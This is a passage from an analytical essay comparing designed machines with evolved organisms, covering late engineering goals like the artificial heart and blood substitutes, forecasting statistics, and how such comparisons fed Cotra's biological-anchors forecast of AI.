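Building an artificial heart that pumps is easier than building one that lasts and doesn't cause clots. A human heart beats more than two billion times in a lifetime, and its living lining keeps blood from clotting. Blood tends to clot on artificial surfaces, so patients take drugs to prevent it, and those drugs cause bleeding. Current devices mainly keep people alive until a transplant. A newer American-Australian design, BiVACOR, replaces the beating chambers with a single spinning disc held in place by magnets. Surgeons first implanted it in 2024, and an Australian man lived with one for more than 100 days, partly at home, before he received a donor heart in 2025.

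Engineers have done better with a more modest goal, a pump that assists the patient's own heart. The pump can stay in permanently, and in a large trial of the leading model, about 58% of patients were alive after five years. It still needs a working, if weak, natural heart, so it doesn't meet the original goal of replacing the heart.

In the 1930s the American physiologist William Amberson tested a blood substitute in cats. He replaced their blood with a solution of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and kept them alive for hours. But outside red blood cells, hemoglobin splits into halves that can damage the kidneys. It also removes nitric oxide, which relaxes blood vessels, so the vessels tighten. Companies modified the molecule to prevent these problems, and by the 1990s several products had reached large trials.

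In a trial of the blood substitute HemAssist on badly injured patients, 24 of the 52 who received it died within 28 days, compared with 8 of the 46 who received salt water. In a trial of PolyHeme, another substitute, on 714 injured patients, 13.4% of those who received it died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of those who had standard care. In 2008 researchers pooled 16 trials of five such products and found a 30% higher risk of death and nearly three times the risk of a heart attack. The maker of PolyHeme closed the following year.

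South Africa approved one blood substitute, Hemopure, in 2001, but neither the United States nor the European Union has approved any for general transfusion. Work continues, and the Pentagon's research agency committed about $46 million in 2023 to a substitute for whole blood. A Japanese team has tested hemoglobin wrapped in fatty capsules on healthy volunteers. Design would beat evolution on one measure, shelf life, because Hemopure keeps for about three years at room temperature, compared with six weeks in a refrigerator for donated red cells.

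**Nitrogen fixation at ordinary temperature and pressure.** Plants need nitrogen, but the two atoms in each nitrogen molecule in the air are bound so tightly that few chemicals can separate them. Some bacteria separate them in ordinary soil with an enzyme called nitrogenase, which turns nitrogen into ammonia. Industry uses the Haber–Bosch process, which dates from before the First World War and needs about 400–500°C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure.

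Chemists have looked for a way to make ammonia under milder conditions since the 1960s, when they first got nitrogen to react with metal compounds at room temperature. In 2003 Dmitry Yandulov and Richard Schrock at MIT made ammonia with a molybdenum catalyst under ordinary conditions, but each molecule of catalyst produced only about eight molecules of ammonia before it stopped working. By 2019 a team in Tokyo had raised the yield to 4,350 molecules, at about the speed of the natural enzyme. But this reaction consumes samarium diiodide, which is far too expensive for making fertilizer.

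Some reported successes were false. Many experiments measured so little ammonia that contamination from air, human breath or laboratory gloves could be mistaken for a result. In 2019 a group led by researchers in Denmark and at Stanford published a set of checks, and several apparent successes with electricity failed them. A count of published claims would therefore have recorded the goal as met too early.

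The goal of fixing nitrogen at ordinary temperature and pressure also specifies a method. The function is to turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use, and the Haber–Bosch process supplies roughly as much usable nitrogen as all the bacteria on land. Organisms are better at making it in small amounts wherever a plant needs it, without a factory.

Artificial muscles made of air-filled tubes that shorten as they inflate date from the 1950s, when the American physicist Joseph McKibben made them to move the paralyzed hand of his daughter, who had polio. Engineers have since tried plastics that change shape when a voltage is applied. In 1999 Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory challenged them to build an arm from such materials that could beat a person at arm wrestling. Three arms competed in 2005 against a 17-year-old student, Panna Felsen, who beat them all.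 The longest match lasted 26 seconds. In a second contest a year later, instruments measured the arms' performance at about a hundredth of the student's.

Artificial muscles do much better on individual measures. In 2014 a team led from the University of Texas at Dallas twisted fishing line into coils that contract when heated. The coils lifted about 100 times as much as human muscle of the same length and weight, but turned only about 1% of the heat into work. As with running robots, excelling on one measure is not enough to make a good muscle. Engineers usually don't need artificial muscles, because electric motors already match muscle on torque and far exceed it on power.

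| Goal | Work began | What people mostly use in 2026 | Entry for the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total artificial heart | 1964 | Donor hearts; pumps that assist the heart | Organisms lead |
| Blood substitute | 1930s | Donated blood | Organisms lead, except on storage |
| Nitrogen fixation at ordinary temperature and pressure | 1960s | Haber–Bosch factories and bacteria | Level on amount; organisms lead on small scale |
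| Artificial muscle | 1950s | Electric motors and hydraulics | Machines lead on power; level on torque |

The best replacement for a person's heart or blood still comes from another person, but engineers found another route for nitrogen and muscle. Counting all four as losses would therefore understate what design has achieved. Edgerton recommends comparing a new technology with the best available alternative rather than with nothing, and the same rule works for a technology that never arrived.

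### Fusion power

Fusion power is a useful case because researchers have long been predicting when it would arrive. Its delay is not evidence that evolution outperforms design, because no organism gets energy by fusing atoms.

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) fitted a curve to estimates from 45 publications, dated 1985 to 2022, of when a fusion plant would first feed the grid. The estimated wait was about 19 years in 1993, 28 in 2003, 28 in 2013 and 18 in 2023. Takeda and colleagues see this as progress. Adding each wait to its year gives expected arrival dates of 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date moved 29 years later between 1993 and 2013 and then stayed the same until 2023, which is a modest improvement.

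The data are rough. Takeda and colleagues counted every mention of a date as an estimate, including about a dozen versions of the joke that fusion is always 30 or 50 years away. But nearly all of those jokes were about commercial plants, so they hardly affect the figures for the first plant.

Whether fusion has produced a net gain depends on which energy inputs are counted. In 2022, a fuel pellet at the laser laboratory in Livermore, California, gave off more energy than the lasers delivered to it. No other machine has done this so far, according to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own machine to be next. The company raised another $1 billion in July, as Dina (2026) reports in *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn*. The physicist John Holdren counts the electricity that the whole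 installation uses. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026), he estimates that Livermore's best shot could have returned about an eightieth of that electricity.

Holdren writes that nearly 70 years of research and many tens of billions of dollars have not produced a true energy gain, and he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

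### How dropping unreached goals shortens the wait

If nobody has reached a goal by the date of the count, statisticians call it a censored case. Its waiting time is unknown but at least as long as the wait so far. The term is common in medicine, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends, so researchers know only that they lived at least that long.

In the imaginary example below, a researcher in 2026 looks at ten goals. Engineers began work on five of them in 1906 and on the other five in 1996.

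| Goal | Work began | Reached | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1906 | 1916 | 10 |
| B | 1906 | 1926 | 20 |
| C | 1906 | 1946 | 40 |
| D | 1906 | 1966 | 60 |
| E | 1906 | Not yet | 120 so far |
| F | 1996 | 2006 | 10 |
| G | 1996 | 2016 | 20 |
| H | 1996 | Not yet | 30 so far |
| I | 1996 | Not yet | 30 so far |
| J | 1996 | Not yet | 30 so far |

If the researcher drops the four unreached goals, the other six took 10, 10, 20, 20, 40 and 60 years, with a median of 20. The older and recent goals have the same record over their first 30 years, but among those that were reached, the older ones took 32.5 years on average and the recent ones 15. Engineers seem to have sped up only because a goal from 1996 that needs 40 years cannot have been reached yet.

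The standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each goal for as long as anyone has observed it:

1. After 10 years, two of the ten goals have arrived, which leaves 80% unreached.
2. After 20 years, two of the remaining eight arrive. That leaves three quarters of 80%, or 60%.
3. Goals H, I and J drop out after 30 years, because nobody has watched them for longer.
4. After 40 years, one of the three goals still under observation arrives, which leaves two thirds of 60%, or 40%.
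5. After 60 years, one of the last two arrives, which leaves 20%.

The share of goals still unreached falls below half at year 40, so the median wait is 40 years, twice the first answer. The method assumes that the recent goals will be reached at the same pace as the older ones. The estimate would be too long if engineers are now faster, and too short if the easy goals are already done.

The same thing happens with real machines that replace organs. In 1931, the American surgeon John Gibbon conceived of a machine to do the work of the heart and lungs during surgery. He first operated successfully with one 22 years later, in 1953. The artificial kidney took about 32 years, from experiments on dogs in 1913 to the first patient it saved in 1945. Someone who averaged the two would conclude that such machines take 27 years. That average would leave out the total artificial heart, which has taken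 62 years so far.

Studies of forecast errors have the same problem. Fye and colleagues report that forecasters overestimate the wait for an event as often as they underestimate it. But nobody can calculate how late an event is until it happens, so such a comparison can include unmet goals only as minimum delays.

### "Not yet" is not "never"

A defender of design can object that most of these goals may still be met. A plasma physicist with 60 years in the field writes in Physics Today that people used to joke that electric rocket engines were always 30 years away, as they do about fusion. These engines, which push a spacecraft by accelerating charged particles, were an experimental curiosity for decades, but thousands of satellites now use them.

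In 1984 the embryologists James McGrath and Davor Solter, who had failed to clone mice, wrote in *Science* that cloning mammals by simply transferring a cell's nucleus was "biologically impossible". Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born 12 years later. Japan's experts were more accurate in 1971, predicting a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000. But in the survey they answered just before Dolly was announced in 1997, they expected livestock cloning in 2015, about 19 years after her birth.

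People can also return to goals after losing interest in them. Japan's 1977 survey forecast that programming by voice would be practical by 1996. In 2009 assessors listed it as unrealized for lack of demand. Programmers can now speak their instructions to an AI system that writes the code.

Yokoo reports that 20–30% of the topics that experts had forecast for after the assessment date had already come true, at least partly. In the life sciences, 29 of 46 such topics in the fifth survey had done so. In energy and space, only one or two topics came true early.

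Electric engines and Dolly both arrived after experts had written them off, so the lack of a permanent artificial heart does not show that one is impossible. These examples do not support claims about how fast design works, because an invention that arrives 30 years late has still taken 30 years longer than promised. They were also chosen because they arrived. Estimating how often written-off goals are eventually achieved would require a list of everything experts had written off, including human hibernation.

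Evolution deserves the same allowance for what it has not yet produced, since natural selection continues. Factories began making nylon in the 1930s, and by 1975 Japanese researchers had found bacteria living on waste from nylon production, including compounds that had not existed in nature. But bacteria breed fast and exist in enormous numbers, and animals have gone hundreds of millions of years without evolving diamond in their skin.

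## Adding up the comparisons and weighing them

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the main earlier attempt to compare evolution with engineering across many fields, in an informal eight-page document with figures from about 2018. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, drew on it in a 2020 report that forecast when AI would transform the world economy.

*Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's report, explains how Cotra estimated the computation a machine would need to match a human brain. A colleague had estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A machine might need more or fewer, depending on whether engineers design worse or better than evolution. Cotra looked at how engineers and evolution had compared on other problems and assumed that a machine would need ten times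 as many operations as the brain.

### Christiano's nine rows

Christiano asked how much energy or mass designed and evolved systems each need to reach a given level of performance. To compare manufacturing costs, he converted prices into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, so a $1,000 machine counts as 20,000 kilowatt-hours. For an organ, he counted the food energy in its tissue. He thought this might overstate evolution's efficiency by up to a factor of ten, because energy is only a small part of what a manufacturer pays for.

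| Device | Measure | Machine against organism, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1–2 worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Time to pay back its cost | 4 worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into fuel | Time to pay back its cost | 2 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Computation per watt | 1–2 worse |
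| V100 computer chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
| Light detector | Performance for its power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse |

Biology leads in eight of the nine rows. Christiano concluded that human devices are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that manufacturing costs add a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He still found the gap surprisingly small and consistent. He also wanted a more representative sample but found it hard to say what that would mean.

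Several rows are weaker than the table suggests. The document gives no calculation for locomotion, only a list of things to look up. Its text puts the fuel plant about a thousand times behind the liver, but the table puts it a hundred times behind. For dialysis, Christiano guessed from the kidneys' weight that they use half a watt. They use much more than their weight implies, about 8% of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 6 watts. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week, so it uses less than 30 times as much power as the kidneys, rather than about 340 times as much.

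The choice of rows probably biases the table in both directions. Christiano left out most of the liver's work because nobody has described it well enough to copy, and he worried that this would tend to be true of the hardest organs. Leaving them out favors machines. But every row measures what a device consumes or costs relative to its performance, and none measures how much it can lift or how fast it can go. This favors evolution, because it excludes advantages such as an aircraft's 10,000-fold lead on cargo.

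### Solar panels and chips at 2026 figures

Christiano priced solar power at $1 per watt of capacity, which he converted to 20 kilowatt-hours per watt. A panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun to produce that much, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. He compared this with water plants that double in half a day, which gives a ratio of 8,000.

By the mid-2020s, large solar farms cost about $0.70 per watt on average worldwide. At that price, the payback time falls to 2,800 days and the ratio to 5,600, which hardly changes the row. Measuring payback in energy instead of money makes a bigger difference. Making and installing a solar panel takes about as much energy as it generates in a year, and the fastest-growing duckweed on record doubles in about 29 hours. The ratio is then about 300, or 2.5 orders of magnitude instead of 4.

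Chips have improved more. Christiano estimated that Nvidia's V100 chip performs 50 trillion operations per second on 300 watts and the brain 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times better per watt. He reduced that factor to about 30, partly because the chip calculates more precisely than a brain probably needs to.

Nvidia's B200, a chip that many data centers use in 2026, has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second at the same precision and draws 1,000 watts. Christiano counted only 40% of the V100's advertised peak. Applying that discount to the B200 gives 900 trillion operations per second, and after the same adjustments the brain is ahead by a factor of about six.

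That factor is far smaller than the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does. Alexander reports that the estimate Cotra used runs from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Even without Christiano's adjustments, the B200 would do almost twice as many operations per watt as the brain at the low end, while the brain would do about 5,600 times as many as the B200 at the high end. This report therefore scores the comparison as a tie.

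### A gap that changes with the date

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused OpenPhil of relying on bad forecasts, with Cotra's as the main example. The most detailed criticism of Christiano's table came from a commenter on the post who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. The commenter defended Cotra's approach as better than any other way of forecasting AI, but described one of its assumptions as crazy, namely that at any given time the gap between natural and artificial things is about the same in every field.

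The commenter called the evidence for a constant gap "very small and fragile". There are few comparisons, and many rest on rough guesses. Another researcher could not easily repeat them, because the document does not fully explain how to choose the measures. Nobody had checked whether the gap was also constant in 1950 or 2000. There was also no theory of why it should be constant, though the commenter sketched one. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible designs, how well each does might depend mainly on how much of the range of designs it can search. The gap would then be similar in every field, at least on measures that both optimize.

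Christiano's notes on history allow a rough check of earlier dates. He estimates that computation per watt improved about a thousandfold between 2000 and 2018. The price of a camera for a given performance fell about ten-thousandfold from 1991, and the price of solar panels fell about a hundredfold from the 1960s. Per decade, chips improved by a factor of roughly 45, cameras by 30 and solar panels by 2. Eyes, brains and leaves hardly changed in that time, so if the gaps had been equal in 2018, they would have been very unequal in 2000. The rates are not directly comparable because the notes mix prices with energy use, but that probably doesn't explain a 20-fold difference between chips and solar panels.

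Alexander points out that the gaps in 2018 spanned five orders of magnitude, and that solar power had been much further behind nature a few decades earlier. He still found the table useful because it suggests that nature usually wins by a few orders of magnitude, not by an unimaginable amount.

### A tally of eight functions

The score sheets also allow a tally of whether design or evolution leads, ignoring by how much. Eight functions have a sheet: flight, handling objects, smell, finding the way, self-repair, growth, self-copying and learning. Running has none because it is a method of crossing land, not a function. The tally excludes the artificial heart and the other late engineering goals because they were chosen for being late.

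Each entry on a sheet counts once, so a measure with separate results for two settings counts twice. If the two sides tie, or each leads on part of a measure, both get half a win. Entries without data don't count. Where no machine is light enough to compete with an insect, the insect wins, because an ability that would be useful to both sides counts against the side that lacks it. Organisms also win on how little they need from outside, because the machines need finished parts, sensors or operators as well as energy and raw materials.

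| Function | Machines lead | Organisms lead | Level or split | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Handling objects | 3 | 5 | 0 | 38% |
| Smell | 5 | 4 | 3 | 54% |
| Finding the way | 5 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Growth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Self-copying | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Learning | 1 | 6 | 1 | 19% |
| **Total** | **17** | **33** | **8** | **36%** |

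Such counts can mislead. In the row for smell, machines come out slightly ahead, but police forces still use dogs because a dog can do the whole job in a building and no single machine can. A count weights "naming the substance" and "following a smell to its source" equally, regardless of which one the user needs.

Weighing the comparisons by margin does not solve the problem. On the four flight measures, using the middle of each range, aircraft lead on two by factors of 10,000 and 10, and animals lead on the other two by factors of about 4 and 8,000. Averaging the orders of magnitude puts aircraft ahead by about a third, which does not describe any of the four comparisons.

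### Four ways to weigh the measures

Burden and colleagues found no principled way to average measures as different as a runner's range and its agility. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of tests that measure how long a task AI systems can complete, explains that choosing weights means choosing what to average over. Weighting every task equally gives the expected result on a random task, while weighting every family of similar tasks equally gives the expected result on a random family. METR, the organization behind those tests, compromises by weighting each family by the square root of its number of tasks.

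The same choices apply here, with functions as the families and measures as the tasks. A fourth option, which requires judgment, is to count only measures that both sides were under pressure to improve, as the commenter's theory requires. The version below drops measures where doing better would have brought an animal few or no extra offspring, such as carrying tonnes of cargo, naming a chemical, working long shifts or saving money. It also drops the production-line half of the sheet on handling objects, since human ancestors had no production lines. On the machines' side, it drops growth and self-copying, which engineers have hardly attempted, and distance per unit of energy regardless of weight, which airlines have no reason to maximize. This removes 10 leads for machines and 11 for organisms, leaving 37 of the 58 entries.

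| Weighting | Machines' share | Range when any one function is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Each function equal | 32% | 29–36% |
| Each measure equal | 36% | 32–40% |
| Square root of the number of measures | 34% | 30–38% |
| Only measures both sides were pushed to improve | 30% | 26–34% |

Someone could reasonably keep self-copying in the last row, because engineers have wanted it for decades. The share would then be 26%.

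The type of measure matters much more than the weighting. Thirteen of the 58 entries concern resources, meaning energy, weight, size, money or outside supplies. Machines lead on none of these and are level on two, which gives them a share of 8%. Their share of the other 45 entries is 44%. Christiano's table consists almost entirely of resource measures, which helps explain why it is so one-sided. A table limited to cargo, speed and switching rates would favour machines just as heavily. Machines sometimes win on resources in cases outside these eight sheets. Solar panels, for example, convert sunlight more efficiently than crops do.

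### Adding cases changes more than removing them

The machines' share stays at or below 40% whichever function is left out, so no single case is responsible for the result. But this test can't detect a problem shared by several functions. Seven of the eight were included because the usual lists neglect them, which biases the tally in the opposite direction from a list of famous inventions.

Adding functions to the comparison tests the effect of selection bias. If every function is weighted equally, adding four on which machines lead every measure would raise the machines' share from 32% to 54%. A writer could find four such functions in an afternoon, perhaps starting with building tall structures, piercing and switching signals quickly.

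Adding the four late engineering goals instead would hardly change the share. If the artificial heart scores zero, the blood substitute a half because it stores better, nitrogen fixation a quarter and artificial muscle three quarters, the share becomes 34%. Those goals were chosen because engineers missed them, but machines do about as well on them as on the other eight because engineers found other ways to supply nitrogen and move joints.

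The 32% is imprecise. The eight functions' individual shares run from 0% to 54%, so even if the eight were a random sample, the average for all functions could plausibly lie anywhere from about 13% to 50%. They are not a random sample, so even that range is too narrow. The ten functions picked earlier using the digits of pi would be a better basis for the estimate, but none of them has a completed sheet.

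### From other functions to intelligence

Cotra used the comparisons in Christiano's table to predict a case the table doesn't include. Across its nine rows, the machines are on average 2.3 orders of magnitude behind, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the rows were a random sample from a bell curve, a tenth case would have an 80% chance of falling between level and about 40,000 times worse. That range includes Cotra's factor of ten, but it is wide enough to include nearly any other guess as well.

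Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Together, these trends would make a training run ten times cheaper in about four years. If the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the size of the gap, the two ends of the 80% range give forecasts almost 20 years apart.

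Yudkowsky, as Alexander summarizes him, objects to making the comparison at all. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That prediction looks silly because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They may use computation just as differently, and nobody understands either well enough to say that they should need the same amount.

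Alexander adds a parody in which a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon already travels through space, so he measures how fast ships are growing and works out when one will be as large as the Moon. He gets 2052, the same as Cotra's middle estimate.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems kept improving as they used more power, if they showed insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if there were no better measure. He thought that computation met such conditions and power did not. This is a good answer to the parody, since bigger ships had never come any closer to space. But it depends on how AI had progressed, so it would hold without the table of kidneys and solar panels.

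The commenter under Yudkowsky's post defends the table by saying that the same reasoning roughly works in the few cases where the answer is known. But the solar row changed by a factor of almost 30 when the definition of payback changed, so "roughly" has to allow for differences that large.

Intelligence also covers many jobs, as "liver function" does. On the learning sheet, machines need about half as many actions as people to finish new puzzle games, but a large language model trains on about 300,000 times as many words as a child has heard by age five. A single figure for the gap between brains and machines would have to average those two.

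### What an efficient organism says about difficulty

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts that organisms are often more efficient than machines but denies that this makes useful machines hard to build. He argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution would produce complicated, efficient and puzzling designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes just as well. An organism's complexity is therefore almost no evidence about how hard it is for engineers to build a useful machine.

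Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be just as intelligent, evolution would not have built it, because it would need ten times the energy and make birth even more dangerous. A childhood long enough to train it would also give predators more time to catch the child. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals, so finding clever refinements to a smaller brain took little extra testing. Brains would therefore look as they do now whether or not the simple design worked.

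Engineers can also make up for a poor design with more of something else. Kokotajlo gives the example that if engines were a hundred times as powerful for their weight, a crude frame with a few rotors would fly without the Wright brothers' insights. He hired an assistant to collect data on historical engines and compare their power-to-weight ratios with that of bird muscle. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but not in which decade.

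Kokotajlo treats this as weak evidence, because flight may not be typical, and asks for a study of other cases where engineers copied something in nature. Some of the functions here point the other way, because engineers matched nature on one important quantity long before they could do the whole job. Electric motors have delivered more power per kilogram than muscle for decades, but no legged robot beat the human half-marathon record until April 2026. Laboratory spectrometers are more sensitive than dogs but still cannot search a building by themselves.

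A defender of the rule could reply that power and sensitivity were not the key variables for those jobs. Perhaps running robots needed better control software. But if people can identify the key variable only after the machine works, as they did with engine power for flight, the rule cannot predict when a machine will arrive.

Kokotajlo's argument has held up better for learning. His 2021 essay considers the objection that AI must be far off because it needs much more data than people do. He replies that such an objection must show both that the missing ability is necessary and that engineers will not find it soon. He describes a version that would meet this standard, in which decades of failure and slow trends show that human-like data efficiency is far off, but he is not convinced by it. Large language models still need vastly more words than a child, but this did not prevent the best of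 them, by September 2026, from finishing new puzzle games in fewer actions than people typically need.

The same reasoning applies to Christiano's rows. A dialysis machine wastes far more energy than a kidney and is much too heavy to implant, but dialysis keeps more than three million people alive. The machine is correctly listed as a loss on energy, but that is little evidence about whether it was worth building or hard to invent. The loss does matter a great deal to a patient who has to spend ten hours a week attached to the machine.

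### Planes and bird jobs

In 2022 the writer Alexey Guzey published a satire about people who dismiss AI because it cannot do everything a person can. Its narrator dismisses planes as only "artificial flight" machines, while birds have "general flight". He says no plane has ever thrown a live goat off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick. He concludes that most bird jobs, such as carrying messages and hunting, are safe for the foreseeable future, and that birds can protect themselves further by investing in their children's education.

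The joke works because the narrator keeps adding requirements that no passenger cares about. A writer can do the same with a score sheet by listing abilities until the organism wins. The rule against naming a method helps prevent this, and so does asking whether anyone would want the ability in a machine. That question would exclude throwing goats from a comparison with aircraft, for example.

However, the satire makes every shortcoming look equally ridiculous. A small drone that could hover steadily in violent gusts, as the narrator praises hummingbirds for doing, would be valuable, and people would pay for a robot that folds laundry. A critic who mentions the laundry is describing a real gap, even if they sound like Guzey's narrator.

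GPT-3, an early language model, wrote parts of the essay, and Guzey warns that some of the essay's claims may be false. One claim is that birds need orders of magnitude less energy than planes to lift the same mass. But AI Impacts found that the albatross beats the 747 by a factor of about 2 to 8 once mass is included.

The history of bird jobs is more complicated than the satire suggests. Pigeons did lose their work as messengers, and the Swiss army gave up its last ones in the 1990s, but the telegraph and radio replaced them, not the airplane. Some airports still hire falconers, whose birds keep other birds off the runway. Neither result would have been easy to predict by comparing planes with birds.

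### Counterexamples that expired

Several abilities that people once cited against machines are no longer good examples. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the game. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. Programs caught up with people even faster at recognizing objects in photographs once neural networks improved. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best program's error rate fell from about 16% in 2012 to under 4% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a person who had practiced for the test.

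In these examples, design overtook evolution only on particular measures. The photograph test includes about 120 breeds of dog, which favors a program that has studied a million labeled pictures. In Go, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023 with an odd strategy that another program had discovered. The comparison therefore needs separate entries for average strength and resistance to unusual opponents.

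A list of expired counterexamples is also biased in the same way as a list of famous inventions, because an example gets onto it only when machines catch up. Go belongs on the list, but stacking blocks does not, because trained robot hands still mostly fail at it. To estimate how long such examples last, we would need a dated list of everything people had said machines could not do, with the tasks machines still cannot do kept as censored cases.

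Still, when a lead changes, it mostly passes from evolution to design. Engineers can improve a machine within months, while the albatross will be no more efficient in a thousand years. Results on the learning sheet changed while the tests were still new. In March 2026, leading systems scored below 1% on the puzzle games. With that month's scores and every function weighted equally, the machines' share of the tally would have been 29% instead of 32%. The difference comes from two of the 58 entries, which changed within eight months, and both are for tests that can be taken on a computer. The entries for folding a towel, following a smell through a building and copying a whole machine did not change.
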